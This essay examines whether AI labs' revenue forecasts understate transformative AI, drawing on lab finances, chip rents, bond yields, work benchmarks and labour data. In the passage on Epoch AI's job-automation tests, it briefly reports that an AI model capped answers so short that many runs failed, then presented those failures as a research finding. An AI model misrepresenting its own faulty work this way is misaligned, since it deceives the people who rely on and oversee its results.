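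If growth were only fivefold, revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. In either case, the company could not pay its bills. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would bankrupt it.

The first year of this extrapolation has nearly come true, since Anthropic's run-rate is on course to pass $100 billion around the turn of the year. The second year looks much less likely, because if the run-rate keeps growing at its average pace since July, it will end 2027 at less than a quarter of what the computing would cost.

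A simple calculation shows why a lab might plan for hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue while believing that trillions are more likely. Suppose compute is its only cost, and each dollar of compute can support $1.50 of revenue. The lab has to choose now between spending $200 billion a year on capacity for $300 billion of revenue and spending $667 billion a year on capacity for $1 trillion.

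| Capacity bought | Profit if demand is $1 trillion | Profit if demand is $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for $300 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Enough for $1 trillion | $333 billion | –$367 billion |

The larger purchase has the higher expected profit only if the chance of $1 trillion in demand is above two thirds. A lab that put the chance at 60% would buy the smaller amount and tell investors to expect about $300 billion. The threshold is higher if a loss of $367 billion would end the company, and lower if the lab could rent out unwanted chips.

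Caution also cost Anthropic money, because it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice in 2026. Patel also pointed out that a competitor willing to spend $1 trillion could use the extra chips to build better models. Amodei agreed this would help somewhat but thought each additional dollar of research computing achieves less than the one before. He also said nobody could manufacture $10 trillion of computing for mid-2027.

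A revenue target therefore depends partly on how much computing a lab has risked buying. Anthropic's committed purchases and leases through 2030 average about $107 billion a year. If all of that went on computing and each dollar brought in $1.72, as in the third quarter, revenue would be about $184 billion a year, just under its target for 2028. Payments probably rise over time, so the commitments may support more than that by 2030. Anthropic is also still increasing its spending on computing, which has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

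Long lead times for data centres delay revenue when a lab's forecast turns out to be too low. If AI that could do most remote work arrived in early 2028, a lab that had planned for $300 billion would not get the extra data centres it needed until 2029 or 2030. Until then, it could earn more mainly by raising prices or by moving chips from research to customers.

### Who pays for the data centres?

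Much of the risk falls on larger companies that build data centres and rent them to the labs. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reported that for 2026, Amazon planned to invest $200 billion, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Until recently, such companies could pay for this with cash from their other businesses, but that is ending. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter.

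Further growth therefore depends on borrowing or selling shares. The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, which implies a total of roughly $3.8 trillion. If AI borrowing doubled every year, it would reach $2.4 trillion in 2029, almost two thirds of today's total.

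Amodei's construction figures imply even more investment. At $60 billion per gigawatt, building 100 gigawatts in 2028 would cost $6 trillion, or 5% of current world output. Building 300 the next year would cost $18 trillion, or 15%. Epoch AI concludes that once the leading labs use most of the world's AI computing, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Amodei expects the economy to grow by 10% to 20% a year, which is far too little for that. But investment at the 2026 rate would cost under 1% of world output and could provide roughly enough capacity for the labs to take in $1 trillion in revenue in 2030.

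Lenders might not sustain even that rate. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system could spread more easily to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in a lab that uses the money to rent the cloud company's servers. The lab's spending then looks like independent demand for data centres, but it would shrink if the investment stopped.

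The Bank of England put the big cloud companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. This includes existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, and is not an estimate of losses (Faisal 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Much of it would be harmless if AI revenue arrived on schedule.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, named late profits as one of the risks of AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*. If customers adopted AI two years later than expected, data-centre owners could struggle to repay their loans, and lenders might refuse to finance the next round of construction. The labs would then be short of chips when demand arrived, which could delay their revenue by more than two years.

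## Which signs in company accounts and financial markets would appear early?

The labs' 2030 revenue won't be known until 2031. Customers' bills, chip rental prices and bond yields give earlier evidence, some of it quarterly and some daily. An ordinary boom would push most of these numbers in the same direction as a coming transformation, so telling the two apart depends on how far the numbers move and why.

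### Spending by existing customers

Net revenue retention compares what the same group of customers paid in two periods a year apart:

net revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now / what they paid a year ago

Revenue retention compares what a company's customers from a year ago pay now with what they paid then. Customers who have left count as zero, and customers who joined during the year are excluded. Anthropic's filing puts its retention at about 900% as of 30 September 2026, Rijo reports, which means that customers from a year earlier now pay nine times as much in total. The German investment article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) interprets the figure the same way. Before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

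Anthropic booked $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If the 900% retention figure applies to quarterly revenue, the same customers paid about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion it booked a year later, or 73%. In that case, most of the growth came from existing customers buying more AI. This is consistent with better models taking on more work but doesn't prove it, because retention also rises when a bank extends the same coding agent from 50 programmers to 500.

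A single customer can also account for all the growth in average revenue retention. Suppose ten customers each paid $1 million last year. If nine still pay $1 million and one now pays $81 million, retention is 900%.

Retention has to fall from its current level, and the fall will be little evidence for or against transformative AI. The largest US companies that buy from Anthropic spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. If that share grew ninefold, it would reach up to 0.9%. A second ninefold increase would take it to as much as 8%, and a third to 73%. The labs need far lower retention than that. Revenue of $1 trillion in 2030 requires growth of about 74% a year, which retention of 174% across the labs would provide without any new customers. For $2 trillion, retention of about 210% would be enough. AI's share of customers' costs would be a better sign than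 retention. If it passed a few percent at ordinary companies, their spending on AI would be more like their spending on staff than on software.

### Large customers and work outside coding

According to Sacra, 74% of Anthropic's revenue came from the 11,900 customers who each paid it at least $100,000 over the past year. These customers paid an average of about $2.2 million. More than 1,900 of them paid over $1 million, and about 250 paid over $10 million.

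Growth in the number of million-dollar customers is easy to misread because the published counts use different measures of spending. Futurum Group reported that the number doubled from 500 to more than 1,000 between February and early April 2026. Those figures are based on annualised recent spending, while the September figure of 1,900 is based on what customers paid over twelve months. A company that started paying $200,000 a month in July would be in the first kind of count but not the second. The apparent sharp slowdown after April may therefore reflect, at least partly, the change in measure.

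Anthropic has become less dependent on a few large customers. Two customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, according to Sacra. The top five supplied about 25% over that period and 21% in the third quarter. AI that could do most remote work would attract buyers in every industry, so the top five's share should keep falling. Some investors guess that the two big customers of 2025 were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, more people use Claude than the concentration figures suggest, but nearly all of the additional users are programmers.

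Revenue from uses other than coding would therefore be more informative, but Anthropic doesn't publish it. FutureSearch found no revenue figure for Claude Code in the filing. The best clue in the filing is how much users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan spend. Those who don't use Claude Code spend under $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who do spend about 20 times as much. That is less than $900 a year (1.5% of a $60,000 salary) for the first group and as much as $18,000 (30%) for the second.

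The heaviest users of coding agents already spend more than the 20% of wages that Amodei assumed in his $3 trillion calculation, while other office workers spend almost nothing by comparison. If the $75 a month rose towards $1,000, the case for trillions would be much stronger. A per-user figure could still miss part of the change, because an agent that processes insurance claims overnight may not belong to any user. The label "coding" is also getting less reliable, since people use Claude Code to write documents and analyse data.

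### Usage, prices and commitments

Revenue is the amount of AI work that customers buy times its average price. After the average token price on the routing service Vercel fell to 43% of its April level, spending there would stay constant only if customers used 2.3 times as many tokens.

If usage kept growing and revenue didn't, AI might be changing the economy while competition kept prices so low that customers received the whole gain. In that case the revenue targets would not prove too low, however much work AI did. Agents could also be using more tokens to finish the same amount of work, for instance by rereading files or attempting a task five times. Or customers might have switched to small models. In one week in August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, another routing service, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. At list prices, a token from Opus cost more than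 20 times as much as one from Luna. Usage is therefore worth tracking only alongside some count of finished work.

Labs' revenue can also grow before their customers benefit much from AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which found that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Such companies may cut their spending at the next budget review, since many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice.

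Customers' advance commitments are therefore worth watching. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, up 28% in three months, while quarterly revenue grew 47%. That equals about two months of sales at the October run-rate, and Anthropic's own commitments to buy and lease computing capacity are 65 times as large. A company that had handed a department's work to AI and could no longer staff the department would want its AI supply guaranteed for years. Most of Anthropic's customers evidently don't feel that need yet. A jump in contracted revenue would be a good sign that they had begun to, though a weaker one if Anthropic had won the commitments with discounts, which it already offers.

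### Rents on AI chips

An AI chip normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, because newer chips do the same work for less. Suppose a new chip does three times as much work as an old one and rents for $6 an hour. Nobody should pay more than $2 an hour for the old chip if new ones are available. But if the new chips are sold out and a lab can earn $5 from an hour of the old chip's work, it will pay up to $5. Rising rents on old chips therefore suggest that demand for AI work exceeds what the supply of chips can meet.

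Buyers were clearly short of chips. Rents rose by about 30% in the period to May 2026. More recently, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, and $5 billion of that went on expensive short-term capacity that helped push it into a loss. FutureSearch says capacity from SpaceX's AI business will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is delivered in December. At that rate, Anthropic would spend nearly as much per quarter on this one supplier as it spent on all its computing in the third quarter.

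The gap between short-term and long-term prices is harder to interpret. Owners who expected AI work to become far more valuable would not rent out their chips for years at a discount, so the gap may mean they expect the shortage to ease. It may also reflect contracts signed before rents rose. New multi-year contracts at or above the short-term price would settle this and be a stronger sign than a spike in hourly rents.

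High chip rents can be misleading because a shortage of memory or electrical transformers raises them even if demand is steady. If demand is the cause, rents should stay high while the number of chips in use grows quickly. But that demand could come from labs bidding up rents with investors' money to train models that never attract enough customers.

The long-term contracts have the same weakness, because they reflect what labs and their suppliers expect rather than what customers have ordered. Labs may also be able to cancel part of them. When Anthropic's commitments stood at $518 billion, about 80% were non-cancellable, according to 凤凰网, so the company could still have cancelled roughly $100 billion.

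### Long-term interest rates

Government bonds are an attractive test because they have no direct connection to AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected explosive growth, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise sharply. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. Expecting human extinction would also raise rates, since savings would be useless.

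The argument can be written down in a few lines. A household can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at the real rate r. An extra dollar is worth C^(−1/θ) to a household that consumes C, so it matters less as people get richer. The number θ is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. If ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and g is the growth of consumption, the household is indifferent between spending and lending when

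C^(−1/θ) = e^(r−ρ) × (C × e^g)^(−1/θ)

C cancels, and taking logarithms gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/θ

With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

Rates that high would be unmistakable, but only if investors were sure. Take a ten-year bond, and suppose growth is either 2% throughout or 2% for five years and then 30% for five. If the chance of the second path is p, the price today of $1 paid in ten years is

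price = (1 − p) × e^(−0.3) + p × e^(−1.7)

Each exponent adds ten years of discounting (0.1) to the total growth on that path (0.2 or 1.6).

| Chance of explosive growth after five years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

A 10% chance adds only 0.8 percentage points, well within the normal movement of bond yields. The ten-year US real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and around 2% for most of 2025. Those levels are hard to reconcile with investors confidently expecting explosive growth by the early 2030s, but investors could still have given it a 10% chance.

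Heavy borrowing for data centres could raise interest rates over the next few years even if nobody expected a transformation. A rise concentrated in later years would therefore be stronger evidence that investors expect one. Doubling the ten-year yield and subtracting the five-year yield gives the rate investors expect for years six to ten. In the bottom row of the table, that is 2 × 17% − 3%, or 31%.

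Past data weakly support the link between growth and rates. Using surveys and bond yields from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that when expected growth rises by one percentage point, real rates rise by about half a point on average. At that ratio, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates. But expected growth explains at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and it was not close to 30% in any country in the data.

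In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. The test therefore can't persuade someone who already believes markets are badly wrong.

### Objections and tests

Uncertainty lowers rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. With this included, the rule becomes

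r = ρ + g/θ − variance of growth / (2θ²)

With θ = 1, annual growth would need a standard deviation of about 32 points to cancel a five-point rise in expected growth. Ordinary uncertainty about the whole economy is far too small to hide explosive growth.

Uncertainty about who gains is a more serious problem, because someone who expects the economy to boom but fears losing their job will want safe savings. Whether interest rates rise or fall depends on how a model divides the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. The extra return that shares must offer over safe bonds rises from 6 percentage points a year to over 20. In Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people race to build up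 wealth before transformative AI arrives, which pushes rates up.

The rule also assumes that money matters less to people as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brought treatments that added decades of healthy life, for example, even rich people would have a strong reason to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods of this kind could keep rates from rising.

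The most direct evidence so far is how bond yields move when labs release new models. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined major releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that US Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their simple economic model, this means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or cut their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.13 percentage points. Extinction and abundance can't be told apart in the model because savings become worthless in both.

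*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), a larger study covering 30 releases up to December 2025, made the result more puzzling. Yields fell mainly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. Under the Ramsey rule, good news should have raised yields.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) doubt that the fall in yields shows pessimism about growth. PIMCO, one of the largest bond investors, suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI could lower rates for some years because worried people would save more and faster growth would improve government finances. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move in opposite directions after open-weight and closed model releases. Investors may therefore be reacting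 partly to who will own the technology, which matters at least as much for the labs' revenue as growth does.

A long-term real yield of 6% or 7%, with no fiscal crisis or credit scare to explain it, would be strong evidence that investors expected transformative AI, but a yield of 2% is only weak evidence that they don't expect it.

### Share prices

Higher growth can lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to discount future profits. If the payouts from the average share grow with the economy, the Ramsey rule gives

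price / yearly payout = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + g × (1/θ − 1))

With ρ = 1% and θ = 0.5, shares cost 33 times their yearly payout when growth is 2% and 9 times when it is 10%. With θ above 1, faster growth raises prices instead. (One sentence in Chow and colleagues' paper reverses this relationship, but the example after it is correct.) Some published estimates of θ are below 1 and others are above it, so a rise or fall in the stock market is weak evidence about expected growth.

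A lab's share price depends more on how much profit investors expect the lab to keep. Chow and colleagues warned that governments might seize the profits, or that the winning lab might not be publicly listed. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 partly solved the second problem. The company closed its first day of trading worth $1.28 trillion, about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Damodaran calculated that a $2 trillion valuation requires about $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue once the market matures in ten years. In proportion, $1.28 trillion requires about $770 billion. Investors could pay the first-day price without expecting transformative AI, or even $1 trillion of combined lab revenue by 2030. At the same ratio, a $5 trillion valuation would require $3 trillion of yearly revenue from Anthropic alone.

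Even then, a high share price would be a meaningful sign only if it lasted. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed at a valuation of $1.77 trillion in June, rose above $2 trillion, fell to about $1.4 trillion after its first earnings report and was back near $1.9 trillion by mid-October. Estimates of AI's long-term value should not have changed that much in four months.

### False positives

A single lab's revenue can be a misleading sign of demand for AI because customers move between labs. Companies often use both Claude and GPT and shift work to whichever is better at the moment, Sacra notes. If a coding company moves $1 billion of spending from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's retention and revenue rise, but the industry's total revenue stays the same. Switching can also make a healthy market look weak. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of some of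 its models and to a strong rival from OpenAI. Adding the labs' revenue together removes most of this error.

If cloud companies kept 25% of each Claude sale they handled, Anthropic's revenue would look 14% higher counted gross (with the cloud companies' share included) than counted net. That difference matters when comparing two labs, but it is small compared with the nearly eightfold rise that would take the labs to $1 trillion.

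*Subsidised prices.* A lab could increase its revenue by selling AI for less than it costs to run. Anthropic as a whole isn't doing that. Kahn reports that serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. That figure excludes the cost of training the models, and some heavy users on flat monthly plans may still cost more than they pay. A lab whose serving costs rose as fast as its revenue would be more likely to be subsidising its prices. In that half, Anthropic's revenue was up about 1,300% on a year earlier, and its serving costs were up 135%.

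Some suppliers finance their own customers. Amazon has pledged to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic has pledged to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Google is also both an investor and a supplier, with at least $121.3 billion of hosting commitments from Anthropic. These investments do not count as revenue for the lab, but they inflate the cloud companies' sales and the demand for chips. Of the early signs, they therefore distort rents and compute contracts most.

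Cash from customers is a useful check on such loops. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so it did not rely on investors to pay its running costs. The next year will be harder, because $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September, compared with $35 billion of revenue in the twelve months before.

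## Which signs in AI capabilities and the wider economy would confirm it?

Rising revenue shows that customers want AI, but coding alone could explain most of the rise so far. If AI is going to do most remote work, the first evidence should come from tests of new models, within weeks of a release. Employers would then give AI more work, hiring and pay would change over the next year or two, and the effects would appear last in national statistics.

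### Whole paid projects

AI has long done better on exam questions than on office work, which also requires finding the right files, using ordinary software and noticing one's own mistakes. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) instead tests AI on real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 of them from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models, data analysis and web apps. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours, with averages of $633 and 29 hours.

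Three evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or 99 projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes that figure from Anthropic's comparison of models, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21%.

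Some of the increase comes from better test conditions rather than better models. The first agents could spend up to $30 on a project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs, while a second agent criticised its drafts. The gain is still real, because customers can set up AI the same way.

A percentage can't keep doubling, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds (projects passed divided by projects failed). The odds rose 27-fold in about a year, from 0.026 to 0.70. Another year like that would take them to 19, an automation rate of 95%, in late 2027. But the remaining projects may be harder than the ones AI has already done. The Center for AI Safety lists transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as work that is quick for a professional but still beyond AI.

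The automation rate also determines what an acceptable result costs. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project and 15.8% passed, each success would cost $949 (150 / 0.158), well above the freelancers' average of $633. With the same budget, a success would cost $363 at a 41.3% pass rate and $158 at 95%. Only the last figure is near the 20% of the human price that Amodei assumed in his $3 trillion calculation. Someone also has to check which results are good enough, and AI can't yet do that reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.

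A score near 100% would show that AI can do most self-contained projects that a client has already described in writing. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect such scores to rise with AI's usefulness but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can automate a profession. A score that stopped at 60% wouldn't show that AI can't automate one, because so many of the projects involve 3D design, video or audio that AI could fail at those and still do a bookkeeper's job well.

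### Office documents and long coding tasks

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers more typical office work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into tasks that end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model in the first test, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

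GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the RLI. This is far below its GDPval score mainly because a GDPval task supplies the material and asks for one finished document, while an RLI project may need several files in different formats that are consistent with each other. A GDPval score near 100% would show that AI can write most professional documents once a person has decided what is needed and gathered the material. Deciding what is needed is a large part of what employers pay professionals to do.

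Many recent scores come from GDPval-AA, a version in which an AI judge ranks models against each other. Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on it, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. On its Elo scale, as in chess, a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing. A ranking of models can't show whether any of them matches a professional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, although Fable completed almost twice as many RLI projects.

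METR's time horizon measures how long a coding task can get before an AI agent is more likely to fail than to succeed. METR times skilled people on software and machine-learning tasks, averages the successful attempts to get each task's length, and gives the same tasks to AI. It then fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is how long the task takes people, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with a doubling about every seven months.

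In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human about 14.5 hours, 17 times as long as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure from a year earlier. For an 80% chance of success, the task length fell to about one hour. A logistic curve in log task length fitted to those two figures (slope b = 0.53) gives about 14 minutes for a 90% chance. An employer who wants to stop checking the work needs at least 90% reliability, so the 14.5-hour figure greatly overstates how much work can go unsupervised.

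The measure has also nearly reached its limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warned in January that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Even a reliable one-month horizon would be evidence about programming rather than remote work in general. On the RLI, AI is no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer.

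Epoch AI has come closer to testing a whole job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that the institute's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

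These results suggest that demand could jump even if ability improves smoothly. An employer gains little from work that is 65% right, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Once a model gets a task right nearly every time, the employer can hand the task over completely. Hong and colleagues dropped basic charts from their test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

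### Do employers hand over the work?

Delegation to AI has gone furthest inside the labs, including Anthropic, where AI did about a quarter of research and development in August with only high-level supervision. OpenAI reported that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*). That number measures effort, so an agent that needs five attempts to get a task right adds the time from all five. The labs also employ the people who know best how to use these systems, so similar figures from an insurer or a law firm would be far better evidence that trillions in revenue were coming.

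The freelance market should be one of the first to react, because a client who switches to AI doesn't have to dismiss anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate they asked for became more useful. Clients seem to have started treating exposed work more like a standard product and looking for the lowest price.

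A 7% fall in more than three years is small, but the best agents could do only about 4% of RLI projects when the data end. The RLI's projects also come from Upwork, so the platform's contracts are a good check on the test. If AI can now do 41% of such projects at a competitive price, spending on freelancers in those categories should fall much faster in 2027. If it doesn't, the RLI probably overstates how much AI work clients will accept, or clients are using the savings to order more work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from that finding, but it is plausible because people who know how to use AI are in demand.

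### Hiring, pay and unemployment

In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June, with about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory also found that unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among workers in less exposed jobs. He expects AI to cause no noticeable rise over the following year either.

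This is good evidence that AI had not yet replaced many workers. It came from a company whose chief executive, Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Most of that period is still to come, so McCrory's finding doesn't refute the prediction.

The comparison between occupations could also miss the people most affected. US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who never found a first job don't count towards any occupation. McCrory finds that hiring of young workers in the most exposed jobs has slowed over the past year. By hiring less, companies can shrink a department for years without layoffs.

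Layoff announcements are a worse guide. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, which cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. US employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so this was about 1% of the total over those six months. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors, or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

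Unemployment could also stay low because displaced workers find other jobs. The "substantial" scenario from Anthropic's economists implies payments of about $1.6 trillion a year for AI's work. In that scenario, about 2.5% of US workers leave knowledge work by 2030, but 1.8% have found jobs in other occupations by then and only 0.7% are still looking.

Pay would be a clearer sign than unemployment. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that knowledge workers earn 11.5% less in 2030 than they would have without AI, while other workers earn 34% more. An ordinary recession would not lower accountants' pay while raising the pay of electricians and nurses that much.

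### Productivity, income and investment

Productivity growth is the most direct sign that AI is making the economy richer, but the effect so far is too small to see. By the Anthropic economists' rule of thumb, with the cost saving from their substantial scenario, the estimated 1.4% of US work that people did with AI in mid-2026 raised productivity by

0.6 × 0.014 × 0.45 = 0.4%

in total, spread over several years. US productivity growth has varied far more than that without AI. It was close to 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about half that in the 15 years that followed.

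Official figures also miss some of the gain, because GDP counts what people pay for AI and many pay nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid. This surplus, about 0.6% of US GDP, brings the labs no revenue.

Labour's share of US income is now about 60%. Anthropic puts it at 59.4% in 2030 in the modest scenario, 56.1% in the substantial one and 45.2% in the extreme one. A fall to 56% would be hard to attribute to AI, because the share also fell by several points after 2000, long before AI could do office work, but the extreme scenario's fall of about 15 points in four years would have no precedent in US data.

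AI investment, already about 0.8% of world output, would rise much earlier, but companies build before they know whether they will have enough customers. British railway investment reached about 7% of national output in 1847, and many investors lost their money even though the railways transformed the country. Building data centres also adds to GDP immediately, whether or not anyone uses them, so a jump in growth during a construction boom is weak evidence that AI has become productive.

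### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, combined several such measures in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Nordhaus defines a singularity as a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computing can replace the other things production needs. If that point were near, productivity and wage growth should be accelerating, and capital's share of income should be rising, as should information technology's share of both capital and spending. Most of these tests failed in US data from before the AI boom. Some of the measures were moving in the right direction, but at that pace they would have taken about a century to reach the necessary levels.

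The spending test is the most relevant to the labs. When the price of computing falls relative to everything else, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else changes by a factor of

(new relative price / old relative price)^(1−σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing receives 3% of income and its relative price halves. If σ is 2, the ratio doubles and computing's share rises to 5.8%. If σ is 0.5, the share falls to 2.1%. A share that rises while prices fall therefore suggests that computing is replacing other inputs.

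The spending test still fails on the latest figures, from Jones and Tonetti's 2026 paper, because computers' share of US business income has fallen since 2000. But their data cover a long period in which computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, and AI that can do most office work might substitute for people much more easily. If so, the share should start to rise. Lab revenue of $1 trillion would equal 3.2% of today's US GDP. If most of it came from American customers, the test would probably start to pass at about the time the labs' targets proved far too low, so it would confirm the scenario but give little warning of it.

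### Why national statistics lag

Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. The table uses a simplified version of their model to show why. The share of US work done with AI starts at 1.4% in mid-2026 and grows at a constant rate until it reaches each scenario's level at the start of 2030. The last two columns apply the rule of thumb, multiplying each year's increase in that share by 0.6 and 0.45 to give the percentage points that AI adds to productivity growth.

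| Scenario | Work done with AI, end of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | Added to growth in 2027 | Added to growth in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Substantial | 1.9% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 12% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Extreme | 2.2% | 5.2% | 12.5% | 30% | 0.8 | 4.7 |

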